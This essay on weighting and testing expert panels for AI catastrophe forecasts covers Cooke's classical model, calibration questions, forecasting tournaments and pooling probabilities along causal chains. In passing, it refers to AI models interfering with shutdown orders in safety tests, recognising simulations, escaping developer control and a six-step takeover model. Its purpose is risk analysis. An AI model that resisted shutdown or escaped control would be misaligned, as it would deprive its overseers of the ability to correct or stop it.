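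Performance weighting's gain over equal weighting comes entirely from more informative distributions. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. In Colson and Cooke's set, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative, which means their 90% ranges were roughly half as wide.

Cooke and colleagues describe the loss in calibration as modest and note that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. That is true of a long test, but on two test questions the average would be about 0.56. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contained the truth only three times in four would average about 0.44, if the misses fell evenly on both sides. So the equally weighted combinations look close to perfectly calibrated on average, while the performance-weighted ones look somewhat overconfident. For a food-safety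 agency, much narrower ranges may well be worth some overconfidence. For a catastrophe, where the worst outcomes lie in the tails, a range that misses too often is probably a bigger problem than one that is too wide.

The advantage is also much smaller on new questions than on the ones that produced the weights. In the 33 studies, the combined score of performance weighting was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on the questions held back. The ratio varied widely between studies. It was 7.5 on one panel and 0.44 in the San Diego study, where equal weights were clearly better.

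The benefit of performance weighting seems to depend most on having at least one very good expert. In the set of 49, performance weighting scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting if the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. The number of experts and the number of questions made less difference. A panel on AI catastrophe with no well-calibrated experts would gain little from performance weighting.

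### Better single guesses

Asking experts for percentiles helps even if the decision-maker wants only a best guess. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and colleagues averaged the whole distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether they weighted the experts by performance or equally.

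This was typical. Over 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was 1.65 times the error from performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times the error from equally weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but a fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. The two ratios imply that equally weighted distributions had only about 13% more error than performance-weighted ones, so most of the benefit came from asking experts how uncertain they were.

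A panel on AI could use this result for quantities such as dates and death tolls, which the classical model is built for, but yes-or-no events like extinction need a different score.

### Are some experts really better, or just luckier?

Cooke and colleagues shuffled experts' answers to test the random expert hypothesis, the idea that differences between experts are mostly noise. A defender of equal weights could argue that one expert was tired, another happened to get questions that suited them, and the ranking would be different next week.

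Suppose 15 experts each answer ten questions. For each question separately, a computer randomly deals their 15 answers to 15 imaginary experts, one apiece, so each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of different people's answers. If one real expert was consistently careful and another consistently overconfident, the shuffling spreads their answers across the whole imaginary panel, whose members differ only by luck.

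The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times and compared the results with the real panel. If luck explained all the differences between experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three panels. It did so in 20. Several other measures also showed differences too large for chance, especially among the worst experts, who did worse than shuffling could easily reproduce. The researchers estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

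This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues also argue that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting must believe the random expert hypothesis, because shuffling leaves an equally weighted combination unchanged. That doesn't follow, because two experts can differ in skill by too little for ten questions to measure. Weighting them by noisy scores may then do worse than weighting them equally.

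### Clemen's test and Cooke's answer

Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights still do better on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time.

Cooke replied that this procedure is biased. Removing a question deletes a mistake by the experts who got it wrong, so the weights always shift towards the experts who will do worst at predicting the removed question. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a simple rule that weights experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives each of them half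 the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to 80% and lowers the forecast for tails to 32%, which the analyst then uses to predict the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times less likely to be right than it should.

The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so weights from a real sample would often be uneven and would predict new tosses badly too. A rule is unstable if one toss can move its weights from 50% to 80%, regardless of how the analyst tests it.

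Cooke avoided the problem by splitting the questions in half. Using 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, he computed weights from each half and used them to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Other researchers got mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe two analyses by Lin and Cheng that removed one question at a time. The first covered 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, while the second covered 40 and found none. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies and found an advantage in 45 of them. On balance, the evidence favours performance weighting, but by less than the five-million-to-one figure suggests, because that figure measures how unlikely the wins were, not how large they were.

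### Small tests and unstable weights

Ten questions give limited evidence about one person's calibration. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five questions and 14% of the time on ten. On ten questions, the overconfident expert also has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05. The overconfident expert's average score does not fall below 0.05 until the test has 17 questions.

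The weights can therefore change a lot when the questions do. In a European and American study of how pollutants disperse in the air, one panel of eight experts answered 23 calibration questions, more than most panels do. Depending on which single question Cooke removed, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% and another's from zero to 59%. On a panel of 20 ice-sheet specialists, seven people's weights ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three of the 16 questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

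The public will see one set of weights and one result from an AI panel, and a critic could easily challenge that result by showing that dropping one question would have given the most weight to a different expert. Analysts on Cooke's panels already recalculate the result with each question and each expert removed in turn. They should publish the full spread of those results beside the main figure, so that readers can see if, for example, removing one question moves the estimate from 0.1% to 10%.

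### When one expert gets all the weight

Large differences in score can also concentrate the weight on very few experts. De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, object that only five of the 13 experts in an ice-sheet study had a non-negligible weight, and ask how few people can still represent expert opinion. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, including one with a panel of 21, the performance-weighted combination has exactly the same scores as the best single expert, so that expert almost certainly had all the weight.

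Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Experts without weight help set the range of possible answers, and removing one of them can change everybody else's scores. The analyst can also use them to check how the result would change if a top expert had been unavailable. These are fairly minor contributions for someone who has given up a day or more. A better defence is that concentrating the weight on a few experts seems to work. In the later set of 49 studies, performance weighting scored twice as high as equal weighting when a single expert had all the weight, and 1.4 times as high when several shared it.

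A public estimate needs to be credible as well as accurate. If one computer scientist held all the weight on whether AI systems will escape control, opponents would investigate that person instead of the argument, and the panel would look like a formality. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these elicitations, usually sets the cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke says this is not really consistent with the theory but has worked well in practice. Organisers could also cap any one person's weight, say at 30%, as long as they announce the cap before the test.

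### The case for a simple average

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue against weighting experts by their test performance. They contend that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Someone may know a great deal about viruses but be bad at giving percentiles. A calibration score measures skill at giving percentiles, so weights based on it may leave the person who knows most with little or no influence on the result.

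Cooke replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, under the same title (*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015)), that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had used none of the extensive public data on expert performance. They answered that only experimental evidence could settle the matter. They have a point, because none of the professional studies randomly assigned panels to one method or the other and then waited for the target questions to resolve.

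Both sides are partly right. An expert who has to state a probability needs to be good at expressing uncertainty, and deep knowledge of viruses is little use if the expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 40% of the time. But a cautious generalist without deep knowledge can easily pass the calibration test by giving wide ranges. The information score only partly corrects for this, because calibration dominates the product of the two scores.

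A simple average has other advantages. Organisers need no calibration questions, nobody can game the weights, and no prominent scientist has to be told that their opinion received zero weight. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) review the debate in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* and say that equal weights often, but not always, do quite well against more sophisticated methods. They add that analysts who use unequal weights should base them only on performance, not on self-ratings, ratings by colleagues or citation counts. The ice-sheet study supports this, since the experts' ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with their performance weights.

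Another reason for caution is that much of the supporting evidence comes from people who developed or use the classical model. Cooke is an author of three of the main validation studies, and Thomas Mazzuchi, a co-author of the 2020 paper, also worked on Eggstaff's. The combined score on which performance weighting does better is also the quantity that determines the weights. However, the data are public, so a sceptic can run a different test, and the 2020 comparison of single guesses used a measure that the weights were not designed to improve. Cooke and Colson also found large discrepancies between some outside analysts' results and those of the standard software, which may explain part of the disagreement. An independent team would do more to settle the question than another round of replies if it wrote its own code, agreed on the test with Cooke beforehand and published the results whatever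 they were.

### What an AI panel could take from this

The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any formula that weights them by their scores. Three-quarters of specialists fail a basic calibration test, and readers of an AI risk estimate deserve to know whether the experts who produced it are among them. A panel can publish its members' scores, under code names if necessary, and still weight everyone equally.

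If the organisers do want performance weights, Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might still choose equal weights for a study where performance weights do better on the original questions but worse on the questions held back. To meet Cooke's standard of rational consensus, the organisers would have to commit to this rule before seeing any answers. They should also publish the result under both methods. A difference of a factor of two would hardly matter for most decisions about AI, but if the results differ by a factor of a hundred, readers will want to see which experts account for the difference.

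Beard and colleagues object that success on calibration questions may not carry over to questions about extinction, and no way of splitting the calibration questions can answer this. In food safety, the calibration and target questions can be close, such as salmonella infections in one province and in the whole country, but an AI panel's calibration questions would be much further from its target question. Weights might not help to choose between the two camps in the persuasion tournament either, because the camps had similar short-term records and would have received similar weights.

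## Choosing questions that test experts on AI catastrophe

Calibration questions are useful only if they resemble the question the experts are ultimately asked. An epidemiologist's record of predicting recent outbreaks probably gives some indication of how well they can judge an engineered pandemic, but a programmer's record of predicting AI benchmark scores may not show how well they can judge whether an AI system would try to start one. Organisers therefore have to choose calibration questions separately for each link in the chain of events, and for some links they will find very few suitable questions.

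### Four kinds of calibration question

Hanea and Nane sort calibration questions by when the answer becomes available and by subject. Experts either predict a figure that will come out only after the elicitation or retrodict one that already exists but that they should not have seen. The questions can be on the same subject as the target question or an adjacent one.

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
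|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

One example was a parasite that had just turned up in a new species of oyster. Nobody had data on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in a different oyster species, and about a related parasite in the same species.

They define "same subject" narrowly. If the target is the number of salmonella cases in a whole country, they would call a question about single provinces adjacent. By that standard every calibration question for AI catastrophe is adjacent, so organisers should at least insist on predictions where they can. Experts also can't look up the answer to a prediction, whereas anyone with a chatbot can now find a published figure in seconds. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to be present, at least by video, while experts answer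 retrodictions, but predictions don't need this supervision.

When a study covers several disciplines, Hanea and Nane advise using a balanced set of questions from each or, if the budget allows, separate panels with their own questions. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring fields. Separate panels seem clearly better for AI. With a balanced set from four fields, three-quarters of a virologist's score would come from questions outside virology, and the highest score might go to whoever was best at admitting ignorance. However, four panels with 15 questions each would need 60 good questions.

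### Sample questions for four panels

These are possible questions for four of the fields an AI panel would need. Experts would answer each with the usual three percentiles.

| Panel | Sample calibration question | Kind | What the panel has to judge in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Of the next 1,000 serious software flaws that a named public database lists, how many will attackers exploit within 30 days? | Adjacent, prediction | Whether an AI system can keep running for a year out of its developer's reach |
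| Biosecurity | In the next ten outbreaks that the World Health Organization announces, what will be the average number of days between the first known case and the announcement? | Adjacent, prediction | Whether an engineered disease can kill a billion people |
| Machine learning | In a named company's next safety report, in what percentage of test runs will the new model interfere with an order to shut down? | Adjacent, prediction | Whether an AI system will try to cause a catastrophe |
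| Crisis politics | After the 20 deadliest industrial accidents since 1970, what was the median number of days before the government ordered similar plants to stop work? | Adjacent, retrodiction | Whether governments will act in time |

The cyber defence question most closely resembles the catastrophe scenario it is meant to inform. An escaped AI system would have to get past the same defenders on the same kinds of computer, so someone who knows how fast defenders react to human attackers already knows part of the answer. The biosecurity question is a fair test of how well people understand detection, but it is less close to its scenario because most recorded outbreaks were natural and a billion deaths is far beyond anything in recent data.

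The machine-learning question is about the relevant behaviour, but it concerns a present-day model in a simulation, and the model may recognise that it is in one. The company's staff may also already know the result, which would disqualify them from answering. The question about industrial accidents is the weakest of the four. A government that closes chemical plants after an explosion is responding to visible harm with a known source, whereas officials dealing with AI might have to act before any harm is visible, against companies that much of the economy depends on.

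Hanea and Nane also warn against testing only remembered facts. The questions should require experts to combine several uncertainties, as the target question does. Specialists who help write the questions cannot sit on the panel, and the published study should include every question and its type. An AI panel that did this would have to label all 60 questions "adjacent".

### Scoring a yes-or-no event

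Strictly speaking, even a perfect set of such questions would test the wrong skill. The classical model usually tests experts on percentiles for continuous quantities, such as days or numbers of cases, whereas extinction is a yes-or-no event. Cooke proposed a version for such events, but Hanea and Nane report that few studies have applied it, that the standard software does not include it and that it needs many more calibration questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question, because there is no reason to believe that someone who does well at one task will do well at another. In a couple of studies, people who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. This is a concern for a causal chain, because every link after the first is a judgment about what happens if something else does.

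Testing experts on yes-or-no events takes more questions than testing them on percentiles. Ten percentile questions all test the same claim, that the truth falls outside the outer percentiles one time in ten. With yes-or-no events, an expert may say 2% for one, 30% for the next and 60% for a third, and each probability has to be checked against its own set of events. If the expert correctly gives fifty independent events a 2% chance each, one should happen on average, but there is a 36% chance that none will. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

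The problem gets worse as events get rarer. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent cases, the chance of never seeing it is

$$P(\text{no events}) = (1-p)^n$$

In the persuasion tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If humanity survived in all of 100 independent worlds like this one, that result would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1, because its probability is 0.68 if the true rate is 0.38% and 0.05 if it is 3%. Exactly one extinction among the 100 would still slightly favour the superforecasters, with a probability of 0.26 at the lower rate and 0.15 at the higher one.

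Casting the same doubt on the 0.38% estimate itself would take 787 worlds without an extinction, and about three million for the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030.

There is only one world to observe, and its separate years can't substitute for separate worlds. The AI systems of 2060 will differ from those of 2026, and whatever makes one year dangerous will probably make the next one dangerous too. Nobody could ever record a human extinction either, because anyone counting extinctions must be alive and will count zero, whether humanity has been safe or lucky.

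Organisers can avoid part of the problem by turning rare events into counts, as in the question about 1,000 software flaws. Each flaw is a yes-or-no case, but the total is a number for which experts can give percentiles. The batch has to be large, because small counts leave too few whole numbers for the percentiles. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one diseased reef out of ten. The only lower whole number is zero, and a 5th percentile of zero would imply a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of diseased reefs.

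For the target question, it is safer to ask epidemiologists directly for the probability of a billion deaths, and admit that the test did not cover this kind of question, than to ask for percentiles of the death toll and calculate the probability from them. The calculated probability can depend heavily on the scale the analyst uses. Suppose the lowest 5th percentile on the panel is 1,000 deaths and the highest 95th percentile is 900 million. Under the standard method, the analyst extends the range by 10% at each end, so it stops at about 990 million and every expert's probability of a billion deaths is zero. Hanea and Nane recommend a logarithmic scale for answers that span more than four orders of magnitude. If the analyst extends the range on that scale, it ends at about 3.5 billion, and the most worried expert's probability of a billion deaths becomes 4.6%, even though that expert's answers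 have not changed.

### How the persuasion tournament's forecasts turned out

The best available evidence on whether short-term tests help comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

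The two groups were not equally good at forecasting AI, however:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
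| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, superforecasters much more so than experts. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

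In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change came quickly, and less accurate on climate, where it didn't. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the two groups were about equally accurate on the whole set partly because of which topics the organisers included. The experts would have done better than the superforecasters on a set with only AI questions.

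Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. An algorithm that always predicts no change would also put the chance of extinction at zero, but its accuracy on these questions is no reason to believe that forecast.

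The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants gave estimates of the risks by 2100 similar to everyone else's, so giving them extra weight would barely have changed the result.

Short-term skill may still matter despite this result, because thirty-eight questions measure it noisily, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If skill accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

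### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

An AI panel that needs calibration questions sooner could borrow them from LEAP, which began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Recent waves had covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and AI's role in AI research.

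Many of LEAP's questions ask for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, so an analyst can score the answers with Cooke's method, expecting a quarter of the true values to fall in each of the four intervals. That makes LEAP the closest thing to a ready-made calibration test on AI. But none of its expert categories covers biology or medicine, so it can't supply a biosecurity panel. Quartiles also test only the middle of an expert's distribution, and catastrophes are in the tails. Finally, many questions resolve in 2030 or 2040, too late for a panel that wants to report next year.

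Some questions have also become outdated very quickly. In the fourth wave, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points and luck could easily decide who forecast best. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and examine their beliefs about other topics, which would be useful information for an AI panel.

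### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's most striking question so far is about mathematics. In August and September 2025 it asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' answers:

| Deadline (31 December) | Median | Middle half of experts |
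|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

AI helped settle two of the problems in 2026. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

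Murphy and colleagues set stricter terms for a yes answer for 2027 than readers might now assume. They require credible reports from the Clay institute either that an AI found a solution or that the people who found it say AI gave them substantial help. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is no.

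Neither proof has clearly met those terms yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but says that rigorous human understanding is still to come and defends an unhurried evaluation. A generous reader could count this statement as the required report. But Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the five specialists would still have to vote. The Navier–Stokes proof should need no vote because OpenAI's AI agents found it, but Clay's statement refers only to "claims" that somebody has settled the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which shouldn't matter because LEAP's terms don't require anyone to win it.

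Some forecasters seem to have missed this last point. Many who gave low probabilities argued that Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so the early deadlines were almost impossible to meet. They may have been right about the prize, but the question was about a report that a solution exists.

The scoring could therefore favour the expert with the worse judgment about AI. If Clay is still deliberating at the end of 2027 and the question resolves no, an expert who gave 3% because they thought AI could never do such mathematics will outscore one who gave 50% and was right about the mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still. It requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because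 Alpöge worked on it too. Organisers who want to test judgment about AI should ask about the proof rather than an institution's response to it.

Events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten, so this surprise alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. But their forecasts have been too slow on almost everything in AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and their forecasts were just slightly too high.

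These errors are probably one mistake repeated many times. Cooke's calibration score assumes independent questions, so an analyst who used ten AI benchmarks would count one wrong belief about the speed of progress as ten separate errors. A good question set would include a few benchmark questions and others on topics such as how often safety tests catch problems or how fast regulators act.

A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will progress also isn't necessarily as wrong about extinction. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk stayed well below the AI experts' even when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

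### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried to score forecasts without knowing the true answer. They divide forecasters with good records into two independent groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median, and give bigger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to win is to work hard to find the truth.

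People could also win by all making little effort. The paper imagines Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero with no effort, on 100 million after a quick web search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all expect one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. The remedy is to include at least one person who everybody knows will do the work. If Anna is that person, Bob and Charlie have to do the work too if they want to match her answer.

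In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, people rewarded by this method were as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues then used the method to rank 13 American policies against COVID-19 by their effect on deaths, which nobody could observe directly. The persuasion tournament used the same idea for its forecasts for 2100.

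But the score doesn't depend on the true probability. Suppose the real chance of some catastrophe is 20% and both groups believe it is 1%. Everyone who writes 1% gets full marks, and the one person who correctly writes 20% does worst. The experiment shows that the reward makes people try harder, but it can't show that they will notice a mistake everyone shares. Shared mistakes are the main worry with a question that has never been resolved.

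Karger and colleagues discuss this danger and reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to expect bias from each other. That reply is weaker for AI, where the people with the best general records underestimated progress the most. Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster does better by using the information. However, one person finding an article doesn't change a team's median. More than half of the team would have to hear of it and believe it, and a virologist's specialist knowledge may not spread that easily.

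When experts are split into two hostile camps, rewarding them for predicting other people's answers could even hide their own beliefs. A worried researcher who believes the probability is 25%, but has to predict the median of a group of sceptics, should write something like 0.1%. Organisers should therefore ask for both the expert's own probability and a prediction of other people's. They should use the prediction only to find out how well the camps understand each other, never as a calibration score or to set anyone's weight.

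### Does short-term skill carry over to extinction?

There is a reasonable case that accuracy on test questions carries over, at least partly, to questions about AI catastrophe. Many habits that make people accurate, such as checking how often similar things have happened and avoiding overconfidence, are useful across subjects. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so their skill was not tied to one batch of topics. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time on familiar questions is unlikely to become careful on harder ones.

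The case against short-term tests is that they mostly reward people for expecting things to continue as they are, and extinction would be the largest possible break with the past. A forecaster can do very well for ten years by assuming that nothing dramatic will happen. The failure to beat the "no change" algorithm shows how well that assumption can perform. Feedback is also a problem, because weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but people who forecast extinction have no comparable way to learn from their errors. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) favour forecasting tournaments for this subject but concede that feedback is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They argue that the work would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

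The same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, such as questions that begin with "if". Forecasting a causal chain requires such questions, because each step after the first depends on earlier steps.

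The case against relying on test questions is stronger for extinction as a whole, and the zero correlations in the tournament weakly support it. For a single link in the chain of events leading to extinction, how much an expert's test results tell us depends on how far the expert has to extrapolate. A security specialist who predicts well how defenders respond to attacks is probably better than average at judging whether they could contain an escaped AI. No one has a comparable record of predicting what goals such an AI would have.

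Organisers could test whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy by giving the same experts questions that resolve after six months, two years and five years. If the six-month ranking barely predicts the five-year ranking, there is little reason to use it for forecasts about 2100.

Until somebody has done this, a bad score is more informative than a good one. If an epidemiologist does badly on questions about outbreaks, readers have a reason to discount her estimate about engineered diseases, but a good score shows only that no such reason has been found yet. Even a bad score would be hard to interpret for the link about what an escaped AI would try to do, so the organisers should weight those experts equally and publish the full spread of their answers.

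## Combining the panels' answers into one probability

Once the panels have finished, the organisers have a list of probabilities for each link and want one probability for the whole chain. The arithmetic is short, but the choices made in combining the estimates can change the result by a factor of seven, even when nobody disputes the experts' numbers.

### Multiplying along a chain

For three links, the probability that all of them happen is

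$$P(L_1, L_2, L_3) = P(L_1) \times P(L_2 \mid L_1) \times P(L_3 \mid L_1, L_2)$$

where the bar means "given that". Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It holds whether or not the links influence each other, because the later probabilities already include any influence from the earlier links. It gives a wrong answer if a panel estimates how likely an AI-made pandemic is today when the formula needs its probability after an AI system has escaped.

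The conditions get harder to imagine further along the chain. Researchers ran into this problem when they discussed a six-step model of AI takeover at a 2023 workshop. To estimate the chance that a misaligned system does enormous damage, they had to average over worlds where earlier accidents had put governments on guard, worlds where other AI systems helped defend against the attack, and worlds where it came without warning.

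Analysts often draw such chains as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has probabilities conditional on the events it depends on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends them for cyberattacks, whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do, and notes that simpler models often treat the stages as independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network to combine expert estimates about attacks such as ransomware. The networks quickly become unwieldy because a yes-or-no event that depends on ten others can need 1,024 probabilities.

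### Three answers from the same experts

Suppose an AI system has to escape, start a pandemic and kill everyone with it. Ten experts judge all three links. On each link, five of them say 0.9 and five say 0.1, and the same five people are high every time. (These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not meant to be realistic.)

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average each link, then multiply | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
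| Multiply each expert's answers, then average | (0.729 + 0.001) / 2 | 36.5% |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | √(2.69 × 0.001) = 0.052 | 4.9% |

The last method converts probabilities to odds, so 72.9% becomes 0.729/0.271, or 2.69. It then multiplies the two camps' odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability.

The 12.5% is too low if one camp is right about the whole chain, because it ignores the evidence that the first link would give about which camp is right. Both camps deserve equal trust at the start, so the first link, an AI system escaping, has a probability of 0.5. The worried camp gave this a 90% chance and the other camp gave it 10%, so if it happens, the worried camp deserves nine times as much trust as the other. The probability of the next link, the start of the pandemic, then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1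 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the pandemic also starts, the probability of the last link rises to 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5%.

Although each expert in this example thinks the links are independent, the group should not treat them as independent. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) describes the general result that pooling experts' conditional probabilities may not preserve an independence they all accept.

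The choice between 36.5% and 4.9% depends on why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule gives the correct probability in which situation. Averaging is correct when one of several experts or models is right and nobody knows which. Geometric pooling is correct in other cases, such as when both experts are reporting the same evidence. The worried and unworried camps in the AI debate have competing views of how the world works, so averaging seems the better fit. If there were many such cases and each camp were right in half of them, the disaster would happen in 36.5% of them, far more often than 4.9%.

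The geometric mean has a respectable record. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which analysts improved their scores by averaging on the log-odds scale and then pushing the result further from 50%. For extinction, though, the geometric mean gives very small numbers a lot of influence. If the unworried camp's final answer were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 4.9% to 0.16%. Calibration tests cannot show whether an expert who answered one in a million should have answered one in a thousand.

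Averaging the experts' final answers can hide useful information. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man should ignore that professor's view on the residence too. He could not have known to do so from the answers about residence alone. An AI panel should therefore publish each expert's whole chain, so that readers can see whether a final 5% depends on something odd.

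### Several routes to the same outcome

Suppose the escaped AI system could also start a nuclear war, and this route also has a probability of 12.5%. Given only these figures, the chance that at least one route succeeds could be anywhere from 12.5%, if the routes always succeed or fail together, to 25%, if they never both succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance is 23.4%.

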